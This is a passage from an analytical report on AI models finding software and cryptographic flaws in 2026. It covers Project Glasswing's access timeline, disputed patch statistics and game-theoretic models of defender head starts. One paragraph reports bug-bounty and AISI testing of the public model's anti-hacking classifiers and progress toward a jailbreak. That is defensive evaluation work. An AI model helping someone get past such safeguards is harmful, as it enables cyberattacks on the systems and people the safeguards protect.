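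People quickly began guessing at the missing details. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a privacy researcher's account of that week, collects their guesses. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had been briefed, advised everyone to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods of protecting web connections, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into it. There was confusion in the markets too, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as an effort to calm them.

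The companies had a good reason to warn without explaining. Fixing an ordinary flaw takes a patch, which attackers can read for clues to the flaw. Here the replacement cryptography already exists and rests on different mathematics, so an organisation can install it without learning or revealing anything about the weakness. Most defenders lose very little by not knowing the method, but they can't set priorities. A bank that uses RSA in one system and elliptic curves in another, for example, can't tell which to replace first. Attackers who read Prince's advice also know roughly where to search.

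Secrecy may not last long in any case. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses, but even separate discoveries suggest that a third capable model could find one too. The companies also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research.

Anthropic had handled earlier results differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped find in July, one on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic seems to publish a weakness when nobody depends on the method yet and to withhold the details when people do. This is sensible, but neither company has published criteria for such cases.

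It is also unclear whether the equities process covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Soghoian doubts that it does, and thinks the process is tilted towards secrecy anyway. The charter covers newly discovered flaws in "information systems and technologies" and mentions cryptographic functions that the NSA has approved, so a broad reading could include these weaknesses. Soghoian's larger question is whether the NSA already knew about them, which no outsider can answer. If it knew and kept quiet, companies lost years in which they could have replaced the affected methods at an ordinary pace.

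### Why replacing cryptography takes years

A patch changes one program on one machine, but machines that communicate securely must support the same cryptographic method, so a server can't drop an old method until the phones, browsers and payment terminals that connect to it support the new one. Owners also have to find everywhere they use the old method, which may include web servers, door cards, car engine controllers, and chips that check at start-up whether software is genuine. Some of those chips have the method built in, so the owner has to buy new hardware.

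Post-quantum signatures can also be too large for systems built around the old ones. An elliptic-curve signature is commonly 64 bytes, while the smallest version of the main post-quantum signature is 2,420 bytes. A laptop can easily handle the larger size, but a smart card or a protocol designed for short messages may not.

Past replacements of cryptographic methods have been very slow. Researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for fingerprinting files, in 2005. The first public demonstration of a full attack came in 2017, and the US standards agency NIST set the end of 2030 as the date for retiring it. The move to post-quantum methods began before this crisis, with a NIST competition in 2016 and the first finished standards in 2024. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking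 codes, because the world was already in the middle of changing them. That is true of the standards, but installation is much further behind.

Michele Mosca, a Canadian researcher, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has started in time. It is too late if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the replacement takes, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old method. A hospital whose records must stay private for ten years and which needs three years to change over is safe only if the attack is at least 13 years away. The x is there because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. No update protects data that someone has already copied, which is another difference from a software flaw.

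Anthropic and OpenAI say they have brought forward their move to quantum-resistant encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Few organisations have comparable engineers or money. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods, and new equipment for national security systems faces an NSA deadline of 1 January. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, stresses that the best measure of readiness is the ability to swap one method for another, since the next weakness could be in the new methods. Soghoian warns that a hurried change can also take important systems down.

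An early-access window of several months is therefore too short to cover weaknesses in deployed cryptography. Developers would have to restrict such findings, and the ability to reproduce them, for years, or accept that many systems will still be exposed when these become available. The two companies have chosen to add safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks, but this works only until a model without those safeguards can help develop them.

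### Which parts of an equities process suit model access

Written criteria would also work well for AI models. The questions in the US charter are public, though individual decisions are secret, so the government could publish its questions about models without revealing its test scores. Many of the charter's questions need little rewriting. "How likely are others to find this flaw?" becomes "How soon will others have a comparable model?", and the question about how fast owners install patches can stay as it is. The June directive was not based on published criteria of this kind, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could have predicted it.

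Having defenders represented is just as useful, and the British arrangement is the better one to copy. An agency that gains from a longer government-only period shouldn't decide its length alone. But even the British board has no members from outside government, and most of the people who know how many reports a project can handle or how long a hospital takes to update a scanner work outside government.

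Review dates matter more for models than for flaws, and they need to come sooner. A flaw that a government keeps secret may stay unknown to others for years, so an annual review is defensible. Open-weight models are about five months behind, so a restriction on model access would lose its purpose long before its first annual review. The June letter had no review date.

Case-by-case judgement works poorly for flaws found by AI because there are too many of them. The US process disclosed 39 flaws in a year, while Anthropic alone had about 4,460 unpatched flaws outstanding with open-source projects in November, more than a hundred times as many. No board could weigh each of them, so the rules have to work by category, with disclosure to the software's maker as the default and board review only for unusual cases, such as the cryptographic weaknesses.

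The equities process also assumes that disclosure is irreversible, because a published flaw cannot be made secret again. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did on 12 June, so it is reasonable to open access gradually and correct mistakes. Releasing open weights cannot be reversed, so that decision deserves the heavier procedure.

The exception for partner agreements would be the worst part to copy, because developers grant early access by contract. An exception for contracts would cover almost every decision the process is meant to review.

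## What the 2026 access programmes have found and fixed

By June 2026 Anthropic had given about 200 organisations early access to its strongest hacking model through Project Glasswing. The project has the fullest public record of what happens to the flaws such a programme finds.

### Project Glasswing from April to October

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 outside partners and more than 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
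| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, with safeguards, and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Some business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code |
| 6 October | Glasswing becomes part of a wider programme for vetted defenders |
| 8 October | Open-source projects can sign up for free scans |

The public got a model of the same class 63 days after the launch, but many partners had a longer head start. Anthropic said in April that these partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the organisations that joined on 2 June, only a week before the public release. These newer partners kept most of their advantage after the release, because the public version blocks most hacking work.

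Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI classifiers look for requests about hacking and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the safeguards redirected requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards in all cases, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

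Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted because it lacks these hacking safeguards, which were why the company considered a public release safe. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little, so defenders still needed a version without them.

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it judged its own safeguards good enough. It had been working on them for months, so it may have finished the last improvements in those weeks. But OpenAI had released a comparable model in April, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to hurry.

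Later steps spread the model's findings more widely than the model itself. From August, the Claude Security product used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, SecurityWeek reports. Customers cannot give the model instructions directly. Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, which TNW (2026) describes as aimed at patching, the real bottleneck. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its other access scheme (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

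OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, whose specialised models include GPT-5.5-Cyber and, later, GPT-6 Cyber. It also runs Daybreak, an effort to get flaws in important software fixed, which it expanded in August. Google is a Glasswing partner and also runs OSS-Fuzz, an older service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. Most of the evidence on results comes from Anthropic. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* calls it the first organisation to do this work publicly enough for others to examine.

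### From 23,019 candidates to 75 serious patches

Anthropic's update of 22 May covers its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity ("serious" from here on). Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6 per cent) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as serious.

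Applying that second percentage to all 6,202 gives nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is Anthropic's estimate. This estimate assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely to be serious flaws as the checked ones. If the firms started with the most convincing candidates, the true number is lower.

Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and another 827 confirmed ones were still unreported. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14 per cent. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

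The update also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This is hard to reconcile with only 14 per cent of reported flaws having been patched. If every reported flaw had the same chance of a patch each day and an average wait of two weeks, 14 per cent would be patched after about two days. Even if Anthropic had missed half the patches, the typical report would have been only about five days old, although the company had been sending reports for roughly two months. The two-week average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched. Verizon's 43-day figure for installing patches had the same problem.

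Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90-day deadline, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the work of people who already had too much to do.

Later figures make it possible to test the first reason, that the reports were recent. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities. By 2 November, 164 days later, it knew of 629 patches in total. Even if all those patches fixed flaws from the first 1,596, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them. If a third of the early reports were duplicates that Anthropic later stopped counting, the maximum would rise to 59 per cent. By comparison, vendors fixed about 85 per cent of Project Zero's flaws within 90 days. The reports are no longer recent enough to explain the difference, though unannounced fixes could account for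 some of it.

### Owners who fix their own code

Mozilla shows how quickly defenders can find and fix vulnerabilities. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, according to Anthropic. That is more than three times the number of patches for serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic could count across all the open-source projects it had reported to by May.

Several things helped Mozilla. Its paid developers were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to establish whether a stranger's report was worth reading. They also had practice from an earlier search with Opus 4.6, when Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in bulk, at Mozilla's request, without first confirming that each was a security problem. Mozilla fixed most of those issues in Firefox 148. It could also deliver fixes easily because most copies of Firefox update automatically.

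Claude Security's customers also patched quickly, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. It then ran on Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic's open-source reports had led to less than a third as many patches by November. The customers' flaws may have been easier, but Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code. The number of fixes may therefore depend more on who owns the code than on how strong the model is.

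Companies that own their code can still be slow to patch it. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) uses internal Microsoft documents to describe the company's first results from Mythos. The model had identified hundreds of bugs, many of them critical, in more than a dozen products, including Teams and SharePoint. Microsoft's staff began a "mad dash" to patch them, but many remained in late July. Some of Microsoft's products depend on decades-old code, which makes changes slower and riskier. Microsoft can afford to hire more engineers, so volunteers' lack of time can't be the whole explanation for slow patching.

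Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model gave fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release. Anthropic relayed all of these claims from the partners, and none of them shows how many of the flaws are still unpatched.

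### The autumn dispute

In October Anthropic announced a much larger total. The Hacker News reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scans had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated serious. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) put the Glasswing total at more than 100,000.

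The 129,000 verified flaws average roughly 650 for each of about 200 organisations, which is believable next to Cloudflare's 2,000. Anthropic said that its count of 33,000 serious flaws was probably too low, because it came from a survey of only some partners, and that the "true impact" was at least five times higher. That would be at least 165,000, which is more than all the verified flaws, so either the 129,000 is also far too low or "impact" means something other than the number of serious flaws. The verified flaws have also not necessarily been fixed.

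A month later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much bleaker account, based on Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings and author Garrity's own list of CVEs that credit Anthropic. Of 37,966 findings, the ledger marked 217 as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Since September, nearly 12,000 new findings had arrived, but only 15 more were marked fixed. Garrity's list had 442 CVEs, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them.

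*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism two days later, when Anthropic had not yet replied. The most useful check was *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), published on a German site. It compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and found that the individual numbers were right but that VulnCheck had misinterpreted some of them.

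Both sides have commercial interests. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, and Anthropic benefits when its model looks powerful and useful to defenders.

### What the ledger includes

The two totals barely overlap, because the 129,000 flaws come from partners, who mostly looked at their own software, while the ledger covers only what Anthropic found in open-source projects. When Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches a flaw in its own product, the ledger doesn't include it. The 271 Firefox fixes show how large these omissions can be, since they outnumber all the fixes in the ledger.

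Each entry in the ledger starts as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against it. Anthropic adds the severity and status after it has told the maintainer, and names the project only after the disclosure deadline has passed. Most of the ledger's 7,349 entries don't yet show which program is affected, although VulnCheck describes the entries as findings "made public".

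Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 37,966 findings as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked them, so this number is not a count of confirmed flaws either. Dividing 217 fixes by it gives 0.6 per cent, which makes the programme look worse than it is, because Anthropic can fairly expect maintainers to patch only what it has reported to them.

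| Open-source findings | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patches known to Anthropic | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The last two rows explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic's dashboard counts a patch once the maintainer has released it, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Fixes appear later in the ledger, probably because Anthropic waits before publishing details. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping. Either way, the dashboard shows 208 new patches where the ledger shows 15, so fixing had not stalled.

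Patching had not sped up much either. Maintainers released about three patches a day from May to early September and nearly four a day after that. The number of reports grew faster, so the share with a known patch fell from 18 per cent in September to 12 per cent in November. At three or four patches a day, the 4,458 remaining reports would take three to four years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those reports are false alarms that need no patch, but reading them still takes time.

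VulnCheck's reading of the duplicates is the most doubtful part of its case. Garrity had warned that other researchers would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, and he took the jump from 2 duplicates to more than 1,600 as confirmation. But in the ledger, "duplicate" means a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic can mark a finding as withdrawn if it repeats an already known issue, but it also withdraws findings for other reasons. So at most 419 entries, and probably fewer, could support Garrity's point.

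Duplicate reports are still a problem for maintainers. In early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. By 2 November the count had fallen to 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped including duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop of about 1,700 is close to the number of new duplicates, so many maintainers probably received the same bug twice and had to work that out themselves.

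Other entries in the ledger contain better evidence of rediscovery. By September it listed 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one OpenSSL case, the company AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Some of the 18 may have disappeared in unrelated code changes, but Anthropic knew about each one and had not reported it in time.

### Why 94 per cent and 24 per cent can both be right

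Anthropic reports that 94.2 per cent of the findings that outside firms checked were real, but the share was much lower at curl. Daniel Stenberg said in November that Anthropic had sent the project 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were undecided. So six of the 25 published reports that curl had judged, or 24 per cent, were vulnerabilities.

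Firms check whether a bug exists, while maintainers also check whether an attacker could reach it and whether the project promised to protect against it. Anthropic's percentage includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, and it covers only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Curl is also unusually well tested, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left to find than most programs.

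Curl's 24 per cent is the relevant figure for a maintainer's workload. At that rate, the project in the earlier example, with ten volunteer hours a week, would manage about three fixes every four weeks. Since late October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of the "avalanche" of reports it receives from all sources. Its maintainers no longer have to handle those reports in secret, but attackers can read them too.

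Anthropic attributes the slow pace to human review. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The service, OSS Scanner, sends the model's reports to projects without human review first. Garrity objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers. However, maintainers have to sign up, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

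Review can't be the only obstacle. By 2 November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic lists only 1,862 reports that went to maintainers after such a review. Even if all 1,654 duplicates were among the confirmed findings, about 2,500 would be unaccounted for. Some may be bugs that maintainers already knew about, and Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many others.

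Cornelißen runs a much smaller search of open-source code and has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, whose maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. The projects received an average of eight reports each, about the same as Anthropic's average of seven and a half, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain Anthropic's fix rate of 12 per cent. Cornelißen attributes the higher rate to checking every finding and including a reproducible demonstration. Choosing responsive projects could also raise the rate, and 15 projects are too few to separate the two effects.

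### Whether the head start prevented attacks

So far, the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic look about as useful to attackers as any other flaws. Two have been exploited, which Garrity takes as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But attackers had exploited only about 1 per cent of all flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. At that rate, one would expect four or five among 442, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 18 per cent of the time. Many of the 442 have also been public for only a few months.

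A successful programme would also lead to few attacks. Nobody records an attack on a dangerous flaw that defenders fix before attackers find it, or on a flaw that was never worth attacking. Counting attacks on the fixed flaws therefore can't show whether the programme prevented attacks or fixed flaws that didn't matter to attackers, however long one waits.

If attackers would have used 1 per cent of the 629 open-source flaws that now have patches, the programme stopped them from using about six. That could matter a great deal, since the WannaCry attack relied on only one. The same percentage of the partners' 129,000 flaws would be 1,290, more than the 884 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in all of 2025. Attackers would almost certainly not have found and used that many, so most of the partners' flaws must be less useful to attackers than an ordinary published flaw,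 or much harder to find.

Industry-wide trends don't show whether the access programmes have helped. Google counted two thirds more exploited flaws per month in 2026 than in 2025, but the increase might have been larger without the programmes. Epoch AI found that the number of serious CVEs published in June was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the Mythos Preview announcement. Garrity's list of CVEs that credit Anthropic averages only 63 a month, too few to explain the jump. Partners may have published other flaws under their own names, and many other people were searching for flaws with publicly available models.

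A proper test of whether early access prevents attacks needs a comparison group, and the organisations that joined the programme in June, eight weeks after the first group, can serve as one. If early access works, the first group's products should have suffered fewer attacks on unknown flaws in the following months than expected from their earlier record. The test must adjust for that record because the first group includes Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose products attackers target most. Even so, it might find nothing. Google counted about 18 newly exploited flaws a month across all products, too few to reveal a moderate difference between two groups in eight weeks.

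The spread of open-weight models is a harsher test. When the weights of GLM-5.3 became public in early September, maintainers had patched 421 of the open-source flaws, and Anthropic still had thousands of unreported candidate flaws. Anyone could then search the same code with a model that wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. No serious attacks were publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the following month, but that is only mildly reassuring about the unpatched flaws.

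Reporting flaws can also lead to attacks. One of the two exploited CVEs is the Ghost flaw, which Anthropic found before Glasswing began. Nobody is known to have exploited it before the patch, so without Anthropic's report, the owners of the 700 infected sites might have been safe until someone else found the flaw. Ghost's maintainers were still right to fix it, since an attacker who found it first could have used it against every site, including those that update promptly. But the attacks on owners who didn't update count against the programme, and neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck subtracts them from the number of fixes.

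Anthropic could answer part of the question from its own records. Every ledger entry has a date and a hash that Anthropic can't alter unnoticed. Whenever attackers use a previously unknown flaw in an open-source program, the company can check whether and when it had already found that flaw. If matches are common, attackers are finding the same flaws as Claude, and each month of delay in reporting or patching is dangerous. If matches are still rare after attackers have had comparable models for a year, the thousands of unpatched findings are less urgent than Anthropic's severity ratings suggest.

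## Models that calculate how long the window should be

Patching records show how long each step of a defence takes, but how long a developer should wait also depends on what attackers can do in the meantime and on what is lost by delaying. In the 2000s, economists studied a smaller version of this problem when they asked how long a vendor should have to fix a single flaw before the public learns of it.

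### Why the best disclosure deadline is neither zero nor unlimited

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, gave the standard answer with a model of two decision-makers. A coordinator such as CERT/CC chooses the deadline based on the whole cost to society. The vendor, knowing the deadline, chooses when to release a patch based only on its own costs. Because its customers bear most of the harm from attacks, the vendor takes longer than the public would like when there is no deadline.

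If the coordinator published at once, attackers would learn of the flaw before the vendor could have a patch ready. If it never published, the vendor would have little reason to hurry, and any attacker who had found the flaw independently could keep using it.

An invented example, much simpler than the original model, shows how the best deadline can fall between immediate disclosure and no disclosure. Suppose releasing a patch after x days costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by x, because faster patching is more expensive. Customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $20,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a tenth of those losses.

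| Deadline | Vendor releases the patch on | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | day 42 | $933,000 |
| 30 days | day 42 | $363,000 |
| 60 days | day 60 | $120,000 |
| 90 days | day 90 | $130,000 |
| No deadline | day 190 | $209,000 |

This vendor never finds it worthwhile to finish the patch before day 42, even when the flaw is already public, and would wait until day 190 if nobody set a deadline. If the deadline falls between those dates, the vendor releases the patch that day, so the coordinator effectively chooses the release date. The best choice is day 60, when finishing one day sooner would cost the vendor as much as it saved the customers.

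If AI makes attackers more likely to find the flaw independently, and losses during the secret period rise to $4,000 a day, the best deadline falls to 42 days, at a total cost of about $255,000. A 30-day deadline would cost $453,000, because the vendor still wouldn't be ready until day 42. The same reasoning supports the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic announced in 2026, but only down to the point where vendors can't or won't work any faster.

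Later models added the users who have to install the patch. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019), users decide whether installing an update is worth the trouble, and a hacker decides whether to search for zero-days. Disclosure can be the best policy only if searching takes the hacker little effort. A hacker who would have found the flaw anyway learns little from the update, and the users who install it are safe. If searching takes a lot of effort, the hacker may learn from the update about a flaw that nobody would otherwise have attacked. This may have happened to the owners of the Ghost sites.

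AI makes flaws easier to find, which by this reasoning strengthens the case for disclosure. Landolt and colleagues add that secrecy then gives defenders a much smaller head start, because attackers can find the same flaws. They propose instead giving defenders a better AI model for a while, and use game theory to calculate how long.

### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

An AI lab, one defender and one attacker play the game over 48 rounds of seven days each, or just under a year. The lab moves first and chooses the window W, the number of rounds for which only the defender has the new AI model. If W is zero, both sides get it at the same time. The lab can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model throughout.

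The defender and the attacker then race to deal with the same flaws. Every week, each player attempts one step on one flaw. The chance of success depends on the step and on the player's AI model, and a player who fails can try again the next week.

The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping takes one round and always succeeds. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can instead try to work out an exploit from it.

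An attacker with a working exploit can use it in every remaining round. The damage in each round is

damage = d × (1 − share of machines patched)

where d is the damage that the exploit does in a week when no machine has the patch. The patched share is zero until the patch ships, then rises by a ninth each round until it reaches 100 per cent. Landolt and colleagues based the nine rounds on Edgescan's average of 63 days for software companies to fix a flaw.

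They solve the game backwards. They work out each player's best move in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on to the start. This gives the expected damage for every possible window. The lab then chooses the W that maximises its payoff:

U(W) = u(W) − c × W

Here u is the defender's welfare, a negative number combining the expected damage and a small cost for each action the defender takes, and c is the cost of withholding the AI model for one round. Under an embargo, c applies in all 48 rounds. A longer window prevents more damage, but each extra week prevents less than the one before. The lab should end the window when another week would prevent less damage than it costs.

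### Working through the race

The table gives the chance of success per round for the two most recent AI models in the study.

| Step | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work out an exploit from the patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p rounds on average, so the expected time for a series of steps is the sum of 1/p. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the expected times are

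attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 rounds

defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 rounds

The defender's steps are more likely to succeed, but the defender has more of them, so the attacker finishes three weeks earlier. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker's time rises to 11.7 rounds and the defender finishes first.

The last column of the next table, calculated from the same rates, gives the chance that the attacker has an exploit before the round in which the patch ships.

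| Release | Attacker ready | Defender ships | Attacker ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds | 69% |
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 (embargo) | 11.7 rounds | 13.2 rounds | 58% |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 rounds | 10.2 rounds | 45% |

Early access therefore changes the average order, but the attacker still wins nearly half of the races.

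Machines stay at risk after the patch ships. Installation takes another nine rounds, so the last machine is safe after 19.2 rounds in total, or 134 days. In an average race with early access, the attacker is ready a week and a half after the patch ships, when 83 per cent of machines are still vulnerable. The window reduces the damage mainly by delaying the attacker until more machines have the patch.

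An attacker who starts from the patch needs 5.9 rounds with Opus 4.6, by which time 35 per cent of machines are still vulnerable. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 3.4 rounds, and 62 per cent are still vulnerable.

### Twelve weeks for one flaw, 24 for two

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window is 12 one-week rounds if there is one flaw and 24 if there are two. With two flaws, attacks are about a fifth less frequent with the 24-week window than with immediate public release, and the defender's welfare rises by 3.48, from −13.22 to −9.74. Welfare would rise by 3.75 if the attacker never got beyond Opus 4.6, so the first 24 weeks seem to provide more than nine tenths of the possible benefit.

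Equal access helps the defender much less. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides the same AI model and upgraded it from GPT-4o, the oldest in the study, to Mythos Preview, attacks became a quarter more frequent and the defender's welfare barely improved. Better models help the defender patch sooner and the attacker strike sooner, but users install patches no faster than before.

To test how much the result depended on the exact rates, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of rates at random around their estimates for each of four successive upgrades. Giving defenders some early access was best in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws, depending on the upgrade. For the upgrade to Mythos Preview, the figure was 95 per cent, and the middle 80 per cent of windows lasted 9 to 15 weeks. For the other upgrades, the median window ranged from 11 to 25 weeks.

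Anthropic released a model of this class to the public after nine weeks, at the short end of that range. But the comparison is loose, because Anthropic's public version had safeguards against hacking and the game doesn't include the option of releasing a model with safeguards.

The best window doubles with a second flaw because each player can take only one step a week, so work on one flaw delays work on the other. Real defenders work in parallel, so Mozilla's developers don't have to wait for Ghost's maintainers to finish. Landolt and colleagues didn't go beyond three flaws because the number of situations to calculate grows exponentially. Nobody can extrapolate from one or two flaws to the thousands that Mythos Preview found.

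### Rates from a panel of language models

The rates in the table are estimates, not experimental measurements. To get them, Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert estimated the chance that each step would succeed in a week, based on benchmark results and the developers' own descriptions of each AI model.

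Lorenz and Fritz developed this method in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) and tested it on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one AI system's score and had the panel estimate it from the others. The estimates from the two strongest models correlated closely with the true scores (0.91 to 0.98) and were off by about five percentage points on average. But the panels' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 per cent of the time. On one benchmark, the panel did worst when the hidden system was better than every system it had seen. Mythos Preview was in that position, because it was far ahead of earlier models.

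Estimating a benchmark score is also easier than estimating how often a step succeeds per week in the real world, which no benchmark measures. Comparisons with human experts are the next best check. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated experts' probabilities for a ransomware attack were within 6 per cent of human experts' on average, but that the simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of variety, with the models' answers clustering around the middle of the scale. The second study tested older models, and only six professionals answered its own survey, but it also compared the models' answers with other surveys of practitioners.

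This affects the 80 to 95 per cent figure because the random draws varied each rate by about as much as the five simulated experts had disagreed. One language model played all five, so their estimates can easily be similar but wrong, in which case the draws would be too narrow. The draws also varied each rate independently, so they hardly ever covered the case where the panel was too optimistic about all the defender's steps at once.

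### Checking the rates against experiments

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), which Landolt co-wrote, gives some reason to doubt this optimism. The study had AI agents both attack and repair the same 209 known flaws. An agent running GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and one running Opus 4.7 succeeded in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did slightly better at repairs than at attacks, but the difference could be chance. On five programs whose flaws had no public solutions, repair scores were higher for two and attack scores were higher for three.

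An attack in the main test only had to trigger the flaw visibly, which is easier than writing a full exploit, so these figures can't simply replace the panel's. They do show how easily the order of the race could change. If Mythos Preview's ratio of patch success to exploit success were the same as Opus 4.7's ratio of repair success to attack success, its rate for writing patches would be 0.19 instead of 0.31, and the defender would need 12.3 rounds. The attacker with Opus 4.6 needs 11.7, so the attacker would be ahead on average even during the window, though early access would still help the defender to a lesser degree.

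The game also assumes that every patch works once it has passed its test. Heldt and colleagues checked 524 intermediate and finished states of the agents' repairs in which the original exploit no longer worked, and found that another exploit worked in 92 of them (18 per cent). Finished patches from a careful project should be more reliable, but they won't always work.

The game's time for writing and shipping a patch looks realistic. With Mythos Preview, writing, testing and shipping take 48 days (6.9 rounds), and vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2021. The attacker's time looks much too long. Working out an exploit from a patch with Mythos Preview takes 24 days on average in the game, but the same model produced eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours in Anthropic's tests. Landolt and colleagues found that this rate affected the results least,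 so correcting it might not change the window much.

Seven-day rounds also set a minimum length for every step. In the model, the defender needs at least four weeks to ship a patch, although Ghost's maintainers shipped theirs the day after the report. The attacker needs at least two weeks to find a flaw and write an exploit, or at least one week when working from a published patch. The AI agents in the PaperCut campaign, however, broke into their first victim within four hours of starting.

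### What a week of delay costs

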